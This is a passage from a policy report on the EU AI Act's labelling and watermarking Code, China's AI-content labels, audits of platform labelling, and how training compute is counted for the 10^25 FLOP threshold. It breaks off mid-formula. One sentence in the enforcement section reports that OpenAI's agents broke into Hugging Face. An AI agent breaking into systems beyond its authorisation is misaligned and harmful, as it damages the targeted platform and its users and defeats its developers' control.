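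By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, Adobe or Runway, which all supply widely used image or video generators.

Signatories must mark images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs with both signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark. Text pasted into a message can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

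At the Code's 200-token floor, SynthID-Text's detector missed most watermarked prose in the test by Nemecek and colleagues, so text from a provider that complies with the Code may still go undetected. The Code treats text watermarks as less reliable and lets providers restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. This makes it harder for a teacher or employer to misuse a weak result, but it also prevents the recipient of a suspicious message from checking it.

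Forensic classifiers are optional, and the European Commission did not consider them mature enough to satisfy Article 50. That judgement seems harsh for ordinary English prose, given Epoch AI's results, but fair for images and for text whose author is trying to avoid detection. Providers also cannot rely on stored logs or fingerprints alone.

Under the Code, detectors must generally be free, and they must show whether a result came from metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result that includes a checksum of the file. With this, a newspaper could prove months later what the detector returned for that exact picture. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still read the old marks. If the company closes down, it must hand the detector to the authorities so they can still check its old content.

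Someone with a suspicious picture currently has to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common method for querying every detector, build a shared detector, add a publicly readable "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use, or propose something comparable. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm commentary, notes that the second draft would have made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for images, audio and video. Because the signpost is optional, companies can choose a method that is harder to attack, as a signpost anyone can read is easier for an attacker to find and remove.

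The Code sets no maximum error rate. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples, including content from other sources. They must test whether their marks survive cropping, compression, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing followed by scanning. They must also consider deliberate attacks. But as Garina notes, they will at first rely on their own test methods because no common benchmarks exist. Two providers could then both report good results from tests that nobody can compare. An authority that wanted to fine one of them would have no missed target to cite, so it would have to argue that the provider's system fell short of the state of the art. The provider would know much more about that system than the authority.

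A fixed target would also have had problems, because marks are much easier to detect in a high-resolution photograph than in a short paragraph, and attackers improve within months. Separate targets for each kind of content, revised every year, might have worked. The Code leaves that to future benchmarks, so for now the regulator depends on companies to judge their own accuracy.

### The dropped distinction between generated and assisted

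The first draft of the Code, from December 2025, asked deployers to classify deepfakes and published text as either "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The final version dropped this common classification, according to Freshfields.

There were good practical reasons to drop the distinction between the two categories. A writer may give a chatbot her notes, rewrite its draft and then ask it to shorten the result. Even knowing all this, she could reasonably choose either label. An authority that disagreed with her could not settle the matter with a detector, because detectors struggle with mixed text. With a single duty to disclose, nobody has to choose between the categories, though deployers still have to decide whether AI use went beyond ordinary editing.

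The Code keeps the distinction as a choice of icons: one for content that is fully AI-generated, one for content that AI has modified, and a basic one that deployers can supplement with further information. Deployers may also use an equivalent label of their own. In user tests across several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icons better when the icons included a word such as "modified". A viewer who sees only the basic icon can't tell from it whether a whole video is invented or someone altered one face in a real recording. That difference matters to someone trying to decide what happened, but it no longer affects whether the deployer has complied.

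### Text that a person has reviewed

Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets this rule broadly, applying it to text on politics, public health and consumer safety, and to a listed company's reports to investors. It does not apply the rule to fantasy novels or to a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it.

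The labelling duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if somebody also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must cover the substance and at least include checking the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, and neither is having a second AI system edit the article before a person glances at it. If the publisher uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.

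This means an authority now has to establish whether a competent person checked the text, rather than how much of it came from a machine, which may be impossible to tell from the text alone. It can question the editor and ask for drafts and emails, but there may be little evidence. According to Freshfields, publishers that follow the Code must identify who holds editorial responsibility and document how they organise reviews, but they don't have to record the review of each text. An error in the article is weak evidence that nobody checked it, since careful editors miss errors too.

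The exemption means newspapers do not have to label every article in which a journalist used a chatbot, and it puts responsibility on someone readers can identify. It also limits what readers can learn from the label. Even if a chatbot drafted an entire article about a town council and a detector found its watermark, the newspaper would comply without a label if its editor had reviewed the article properly.

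### Deciding what is a deepfake

Deepfakes have no such exemption. The Act defines them as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Before July 2026, legal scholars disagreed about whether "existing" limited the category to specific, identifiable subjects. The European Commission chose a much broader reading, which requires only that the subject could plausibly exist. Deepfakes can therefore include a realistic video of a person who was never born, but not a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

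To decide whether content counts as a deepfake, the deployer has to consider what the people likely to see it would believe, not what an average viewer would. If children or elderly people are likely to be among them and would be fooled, that may be enough. The deployer's intentions don't matter, so a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees counts even if nobody meant to deceive them. For films and satire, the deployer has a lighter duty and can disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. But if content is both creative and informative, the full labelling duty applies.

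These rules are clearer for extreme cases than for those in between. An advertiser may place a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape without creating a deepfake, as long as the picture doesn't mislead buyers about the car. An AI-generated product image counts as a deepfake if it makes the product look better than it is. Conventional advertising photography also makes products look good, so an advertiser has to judge how much enhancement buyers already expect.

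Results from Rijsbosch and colleagues give a rough idea of how much room for disagreement the guidelines leave. They turned the criteria into a codebook, which three of them, all experienced with AI content, used to classify 500 real posts. Pairs of them coded 450 of the posts separately and agreed in 79% to 98% of cases, depending on the question. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.59 and 0.69 for the main labels. Some of the disagreement was about whether a post was synthetic, and some came from mistakes. The researchers resolved every case by discussion, sometimes after looking into the account that had posted it, but a platform with millions of new posts a day can't do that for each one.

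### China's labels for different strengths of evidence

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies. A mandatory national standard sets out the technical methods. The measures combine visible or audible labels with hidden labels in a file's metadata. A text can carry a small "AI" in the corner, and an audio clip can include a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

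Yu Yonghe, head of the regulator's technology bureau, explained these choices in a February 2026 article, available in English in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The regulator knew that watermarks were more robust than metadata but considered them too difficult for the many small and medium-sized websites. To save costs, it also requires the hidden label to hold information about only the last platform that distributed the file. An investigator tracing a video back through several platforms may therefore find the earlier steps missing.

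Platforms check the metadata of what users upload. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as confirmed AI content. If it doesn't, but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no declaration either, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected AI content.

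The three labels show viewers how good the evidence is, whereas the EU's icons show only what the deployer has disclosed. The three labels also make mistakes less damaging, because a "suspected" label on a genuine photograph is easier to correct than a flat statement that the photograph is synthetic. Their ranking is questionable, though, because someone who has just made a video with a generator knows where it came from, yet declaring it only gets the video labelled "possibly". Files with metadata are labelled "confirmed", even though an attacker may be able to attach a false record to a genuine file.

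Yu states that platforms have no obligation to detect AI-generated content. They have to act on the signs that generators and users leave, but they don't have to run a classifier on everything else. This spares small platforms the expense and avoids mass false accusations. However, content will often get no label if someone strips its metadata and doesn't declare it. People who want to deceive are the most likely to do this, so the system works best on the content that poses the least risk.

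According to Yu, in the first four months China's main generators labelled more than 150 billion items, and its main platforms added prominent notices to more than 220 million. The gap between these totals isn't evidence of failure, because people never post most of what a chatbot writes for them. To calculate a labelling rate, the regulator would need to know how many posts on those platforms were AI-generated, including the unlabelled ones. Yu also writes that the system has narrowed the space for false information, but doesn't measure this effect. The article has better evidence that people notice the labels. In a survey one month after the measures took effect, 76.4% of internet users had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise AI content.

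The authorities have since moved from encouragement to punishment. They acted against about 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items in February 2026, punished platforms in April and had acted against about 98,000 accounts by May. The items from February equal about 0.25% of the 220 million that platforms had labelled by then. This could mean that nearly everyone complies, or that the authorities find only a small part of the unlabelled content. The counts also don't show how many of the account holders had posted content that was not AI-generated.

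### How often platforms label AI content

Independent audits can supply the missing rates, because the researchers choose or examine the content themselves. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make photorealistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos also to YouTube, without declaring them AI-generated. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

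Indicator had run a similar test earlier in 2026 with content from Meta, Google and OpenAI generators. To make the comparison fairer, the middle column of the table includes only the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with those companies' tools.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test | Labelled in September, same three companies | Labelled in September, all ten tools |
|---|---|---|---|
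| Instagram | 14% | 5 of 5 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | about a third | 3 of 5 | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 1 of 2 | 5 of 8 |
| X | not tested | 4 of 5 | 7 of 17 |

Instagram seems to have improved greatly, even given the very small sample. The figures for TikTok and YouTube are too small to show a change. All the September uploads came from one account within a short time, which may also have affected the results.

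Of the 23 uploads that the platforms failed to label, 18 carried a mark that software could have read. Fifteen of the 17 files had such marks, and the other two, from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark. Excluding Luma's files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. TikTok and YouTube say they read C2PA metadata, but they labelled none of OpenAI's files, which had signed metadata and two kinds of watermark.

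Platforms also remove evidence that the next platform would need. The researchers downloaded their posts where they could and found that most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's detectors can read. TikTok consistently added a record of its own AI label to the downloaded files. A labelled video saved from one of the other platforms and posted elsewhere will usually have lost its metadata.

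A test with fresh files measures how platforms treat content that nobody has tampered with. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts from the same four platforms at the end of August 2026 to see what happens to the content people encounter. They searched for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five connected with AI, such as "madewithai". They drew a random sample of 500 posts for manual classification, 400 found with the risk words and 100 with the AI words.

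The researchers found 43 deepfakes in the 400 risk posts, and platforms had labelled 14 of them (33%). With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Most of the deepfakes had view counts available, with a median of 160,000, so moderators could reasonably have noticed unlabelled ones. The deepfakes included fabricated war footage, many invented scenes with politicians, and segments inside longer compilations.

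Labels were much more common on posts that the researchers found by searching for AI terms such as "genai". A creator who writes "madewithai" under a video has little reason to hide its origin and may well have declared it to the platform too. On Instagram and TikTok, where the data show the source of a label, creators had added roughly 40% of all AI labels. A labelling system that depends on honest users will therefore miss more of the AI-generated posts in a search for "war" than in a search for "genai".

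The official data would not have shown any of this. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms report their moderation decisions to a public database, but it offers no way to pick out labelling decisions. Only Instagram and X seem to use its category for synthetic media, and nearly all of Instagram's entries in that category are for posts it removed or showed to fewer people.

### What the audits can show about the law

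Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise earlier audits, which give a baseline from before Article 50 applied. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics examined top search results for common hashtags. About half of the AI content on TikTok and less than a quarter on Instagram carried some AI label, and creators had added most of the labels. Two months later the same group studied TikTok accounts run by AI agents and found that TikTok itself had labelled only 1% of the posts. Another 2025 study looked only at posts with AI hashtags and found labels on 52% of the short videos on YouTube and 38% of those on TikTok.

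Comparing these figures with the 33% from August 2026 doesn't show that the law has achieved nothing, because the studies searched for different things and defined labels differently. AI Forensics, unlike Rijsbosch and colleagues, counted an AI hashtag in the caption as a label. The newer figure also covers only deepfakes found through risk words, which are probably the hardest cases. Among all the AI-generated or computer-rendered posts in that study's sample, 58% had a platform label or some other visible disclosure.

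The dates are a bigger obstacle, because when the researchers collected their posts, Article 50 had applied for less than a month and existing generators had until December to comply. Some posts dated back to 2023. Many of the people who made the deepfakes may have acted in a personal capacity, which would exempt them from labelling. Article 50 also doesn't require platforms to label other people's content. A low labelling rate in August can therefore reflect old content, exempt users, stripped marks or inattentive platforms, even if few of the missing labels involved a breach of the AI Act.

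The upload test is a better guide to what to expect from the December deadline, because the researchers knew where each file came from and that nobody had stripped its marks. If Luma had also marked its files, the platforms could have avoided five misses, but they would still have missed the other 18 uploads unless they had read the marks more consistently. Among popular generators, then, platforms' handling of marks was a bigger weakness in September than providers' failure to add them. The deadline could matter more for less popular generators, which the test did not include. Repeating the test with the same tools in 2027 would show whether providers' marks had become more common and whether platforms had started to read them, although platforms might improve for reasons unrelated to the law.

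These upload tests cannot measure how often platforms label genuine content as AI-generated, because the researchers uploaded only AI content. In the manual classification, however, five posts carried an AI label although the researchers had found no clear signs of AI in them, even after spending a long time on each. The platforms may have detected a mark invisible to human viewers, or they may have mislabelled the posts. To measure the false positive rate, an auditor would have to upload many photographs and videos of known human origin, including some with ordinary edits.

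Both kinds of error can affect what people believe. Rijsbosch and colleagues review research suggesting that an AI label can make viewers doubt a true claim, and that labels on some posts can make viewers more willing to believe misleading posts without one. Labelled posts can also attract less engagement, which gives creators a reason not to declare their use of AI and to complain about labels they don't deserve.

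Whether creators can remove an AI label from a YouTube video depends on how reliable YouTube's evidence is. In May 2026 YouTube introduced an internal system that detects AI content, and the share of labelled posts in the researchers' data rose sharply for videos uploaded in the following quarter. Creators can remove labels added by this system, but not labels that YouTube added because of more reliable signals. This lets them quickly remove a mistaken label from a genuine video, but they can just as quickly remove a correct label from a fake one.

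## How training compute is counted and reported

A company that trains a large AI model knows roughly how much computation it used because it had to buy or rent the chips, whereas a platform that receives a picture usually can't tell what made it. Lawmakers have used the amount of training computation to decide which models carry extra duties. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

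### Why lawmakers chose compute

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes three properties that make compute attractive to regulators. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Governments can restrict access to the most advanced chips. Anyone with the right records can count operations, while a model's skill and the quality of its data have no agreed unit.

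Companies also plan large training runs in detail and reserve chips for them, so they can estimate the total compute before a run begins. They can test what a model can do only once it exists.

The link between compute and capability is looser. Models have generally performed better with more parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and more training data, and compute rises with both. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable criterion at present, partly because many small companies need a test that is simple to apply. A Commission spokesperson called the criterion fairly straightforward, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

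A high threshold also spares small developers, because few can afford to train a model that reaches it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training with 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of euros.

### The thresholds

| Threshold | Where it appears | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | Whether a model is general-purpose |
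| More than a third of the original model's training compute | European Commission guidelines | Whether a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Whether the law presumes that a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model |
| More than 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Whether a model is a "frontier model" |

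Only the 10^25 threshold is in the AI Act. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds that figure. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The other two EU thresholds come from the Commission's interpretation of the Act. They don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

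The 10^23 FLOP threshold applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text, and is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, records that the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission then raised the figure tenfold because the smallest models among its examples came from academics and non-profit researchers, whom it didn't consider representative. As a result, a commercial model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP was probably covered under the draft but is probably not covered under the final text.

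The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP to match a statement in the Act's preamble that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, should count as general-purpose. Its own examples include models that meet either the parameter count or the compute threshold but not both. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is under the threshold. Another with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

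The two American laws set their threshold ten times higher than the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can be a systemic-risk model under EU law without being a frontier model under California's. An earlier federal rule, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required developers to report large training runs. Ansari notes that it also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, if their network was fast enough. Running at 40% of that speed, a cluster would perform 10^25 operations in less than three days. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025.

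A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. According to Ansari, the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold that only the largest model reaches would have to rise tenfold within 20 months to still single out the largest model. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments require it, but the Act contains no formula for doing so.

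### Counting from the model's design

One way to estimate training compute uses the size of the model and the amount of data. For each token of training text, the model first makes a prediction and then works backwards to find out how to adjust every parameter. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward step takes about four. For a model with P parameters that trains on D tokens, the total is therefore

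C ≈ 6 × P × D.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. The model crosses at about 16.7 trillion tokens, so a company that wanted to avoid the extra duties could stop at 16.5 trillion and would probably lose very little performance.

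A company can still get the wrong result from the formula by miscounting D, which includes every token each time the model trains on it. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all. That gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 threshold. Counting only the distinct tokens would give less than 1% of this and place the model far below the threshold.

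The parameter count, P, can also be misleading. Many large models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP with the total number of parameters and 4.5 × 10^24 with the number used for each token, which is much closer to the work actually done. The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Providers of other models have to count the operations in each pass.

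### Counting from the chips

The other method starts with the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak number of operations per second that each chip can perform, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak actually achieved. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 30 days. At 40% utilisation they perform 1.04 × 10^25 operations. At 35% they perform 9.1 × 10^24, and the presumption no longer applies.

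A company knows how many chips it used and for how long, but utilisation is harder to determine. Chips sit idle while data arrives, other chips finish, or engineers replace broken parts. Some monitoring software also uses "utilisation" to mean the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% even when the chip does less than half the work it could. Using 95% in the example would give 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the likely figure.

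The European Commission had to guess at utilisation in its own examples. To justify the 10^23 threshold, it estimated the compute of an image generator from 200,000 chip-hours, a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The result is just above 10^23. An equally plausible utilisation of 40% would give 8.6 × 10^22, which is below the threshold.

A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of its calculations. Many chips can do about twice as many operations per second if they store each number with half as many digits. The Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision, so a company has to use the peak speed for the precision at which it trained. A company that uses the wrong line of the manufacturer's data sheet could double or halve its estimate.

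The two methods can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. A model that comes to 9.0 × 10^24 operations when calculated from its design would come to 1.2 × 10^25 when calculated from the work its chips did. The Commission doesn't require companies to count the repeated work, so a company that calculates from chip use may subtract it. If the company forgot to, it would notify the Commission about this model even though it is below the threshold.

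### What goes into the total

The Act's measure is cumulative compute, which includes more than the main training run. The European Commission generally expects providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning, in which a company trains a finished model further for particular tasks or behaviour. A company that builds a model by merging existing models, or by starting from an existing model's parameters, must also count the compute that went into the existing models.

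The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model generates, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data the provider discards. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to find the ten.

This can decide a model's status. Suppose the model from the earlier example, at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, got one trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens from another model with 100 billion parameters, which generated ten trillion tokens from which the company kept that one trillion. Generating text takes only the forward step, about two operations per parameter per token, so generating all ten trillion tokens took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If only the tokens the company kept were counted, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24. If the company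 published the generated data, it could leave out the compute used to generate them under the guidelines. The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, which is sensible for a company that downloads the data but less so for the one that generated them.

| Included in the cumulative total | Not required |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model, including simulated attacks |
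| Generating non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training the models that the provider merged or built on | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| | Training separate models that only score answers during training |
| | Failed experiments whose results the provider discarded |

The distinction between discarded data and failed experiments is subtle. The compute used to generate a batch of data counts in full even if the company keeps only a tenth of the batch, but the compute used in a failed data-generation experiment doesn't count if only the staff learn something from it. A company that keeps nothing from one batch and a tenth of the next has to decide whether it ran one failed experiment and one successful one, or a single process with a lot of waste. Only internal records written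 by the company's own engineers would show which description is more accurate.

A different definition applies at the lower threshold. For models without systemic risk, training compute means only the compute that directly changes the parameters, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. A company with models near both thresholds would therefore need a separate set of figures for each.

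The preamble refers to computation used before deployment, but the European Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's life. It expects providers below the threshold to keep tracking their totals, even after release, so an update could turn a chatbot into a systemic-risk model. It is less clear how to add up the compute for several versions that branch off from the same original. If the original took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and each of two variants took another 4 × 10^23, each variant is below the threshold, but the total for the whole family is above it.

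### A margin of error wider than the disputes

Providers can use either method, or a different one, as long as they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%. They must document their assumptions. The wide margin is justified because many estimates are made before the training run, when nobody yet knows how often the chips will fail.

An estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP is within the margin if the true figure is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. A provider whose model actually took between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could arrive at an acceptable estimate on either side of the systemic-risk threshold. All the examples above that use 100 billion parameters or 10,000 chips and contain no outright mistake fall within that range.

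The estimate has to reflect the company's "best judgement", so the margin doesn't entitle a company to choose the lowest number it can defend. A company that later learns its model is over the threshold has to notify the Commission. But an authority that suspected a company of deliberately understating its estimate would have to show that the company didn't believe its own figure. This problem doesn't arise for a model at 5 × 10^25, because no honest estimate would be below 10^25. The uncertainty therefore affects only a band around the threshold, and companies can tell in advance where that band is and plan their training runs accordingly.

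### Notifying the Commission and rebutting the presumption

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Because companies plan compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run begins, so the two weeks can start before the model exists. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the provider reached it. With a 30% margin of error, the actual compute in that example could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

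The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or, for a model still in training, forecasts based on smaller versions. It succeeds only if its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards don't count, because the Commission regards a dangerous model with good safeguards as a systemic-risk model whose provider is meeting its obligations.

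The provider has to carry out the extra duties until the Commission tells it that its arguments have succeeded, so it can't delay its risk assessment by filing a long objection. If the facts change substantially after the Commission accepts the arguments, the provider has to notify the Commission again.

Rebuttal should become easier for models just above the threshold, because the Commission says the level that counts as "high-impact" will rise as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the leaders in 2023, but would probably be well behind them in late 2026. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. If it doesn't raise the threshold, it could face a growing number of good objections. To decide each one, it would have to judge what the model can do, which is the difficult question the compute threshold was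 meant to avoid. The provider would, however, have to do most of the work of answering that question.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and impose a fine, and the extra duties apply retroactively from the day the model crossed. But the Commission first has to find out. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers, among other things, the computing resources they used, and must show it to the AI Office on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless they have a systemic-risk model. A company that believes its open-source model is slightly below the threshold when it is slightly above may therefore never have prepared the document that would reveal the mistake, although the AI Office can still ask it for information.

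### When somebody else modifies the model

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than about five trillion further tokens, regardless of the number of parameters. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications went that far, and said the test was mainly a provision for the future.

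A company that meets the test by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties itself and has to notify the Commission. If it modifies a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it needs to document only the modification.

To apply the test, a company needs to know how much compute the original developer used, so its legal status can depend on what that developer discloses. If the company doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. For example, a company might use 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that took 6 × 10^25 to train. If the developer has published its figure, the modification is well below a third of the original compute, and the company has no new duties. If the figure is secret and the company can't estimate it, the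 same modification is three times the substitute limit, and the company becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model.

The test can also leave nobody responsible for notifying the Commission about a model. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the systemic-risk threshold. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative test it isn't the provider, and the first company doesn't have to count training that it neither did nor commissioned. The Commission could reply that the test is only indicative, or designate the model on its own initiative, but it would first have to know that the model exists.

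### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers outside the companies use the same two formulas with worse information. If a developer publishes a model's parameter and training token counts, as many developers of open models do, anyone can do the multiplication. For most leading commercial models, they have to infer the inputs from reports about data centres, the price and speed of the service, or the performance of comparable models.

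The uncertainties in those guesses multiply. If an outsider believes that a model has between 50 and 200 billion parameters and that its developer used between 10 and 30 trillion tokens, the lowest combination gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the highest 3.6 × 10^25, a twelvefold range that includes the EU threshold. This range excludes unpublished synthetic data, which an outsider can hardly estimate.

For the largest models such a range may not matter, because even the lowest plausible figure is above 10^25. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of such estimates, had identified more than 30 models above that threshold by June 2025, and the number must be much higher by now. A regulator can use the database to see which companies to expect notifications from, but the estimates would be weak evidence against a company that reported 9 × 10^24.

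### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not enforce them and relied on cooperation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that, according to an AI Office official, some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones had hesitated to share information. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

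The AI Office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to its formal powers if those aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Limited staff may be part of the reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the powers began. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

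The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler, drawing on experience representing providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects companies to have checked whether they meet the criteria for general-purpose and systemic-risk models. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties, so the Office was already using the classification to decide what to ask each company. A Commission spokesman told MLex that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The evaluation unit therefore has roughly one person for each company.

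Hacking incidents had made safety the top priority. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and models from Anthropic and Meta were involved in other incidents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered security, safety and copyright. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since.

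These cases don't test the compute threshold, because the leading models of both companies are presumably far above it. A test would need a company that had trained a model with close to 10^25 FLOP and decided not to notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser and a secure channel for whistleblowers, but named no model that the Commission had designated as posing systemic risk. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful of these for finding an undeclared training run, since a company's engineers know how many chips they used.

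For now, the AI Office depends mainly on what companies tell it. Ansari found in April that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking reported compute. In November, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures.

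## What a compute figure leaves out, and whether it can be checked

Even if the AI Office could confirm every company's compute figure exactly, it would not know whether the models above 10^25 FLOP were the ones whose capabilities call for extra duties. The relation between compute and capability keeps changing as developers learn to get the same performance from less training compute.

### Less compute for the same capability

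Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025). The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, yet any compute threshold would treat the two alike.

Researchers measure this progress as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. To estimate it, they have to compare models that took different tests in different years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks to the formula

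score = σ(α(C − D)),

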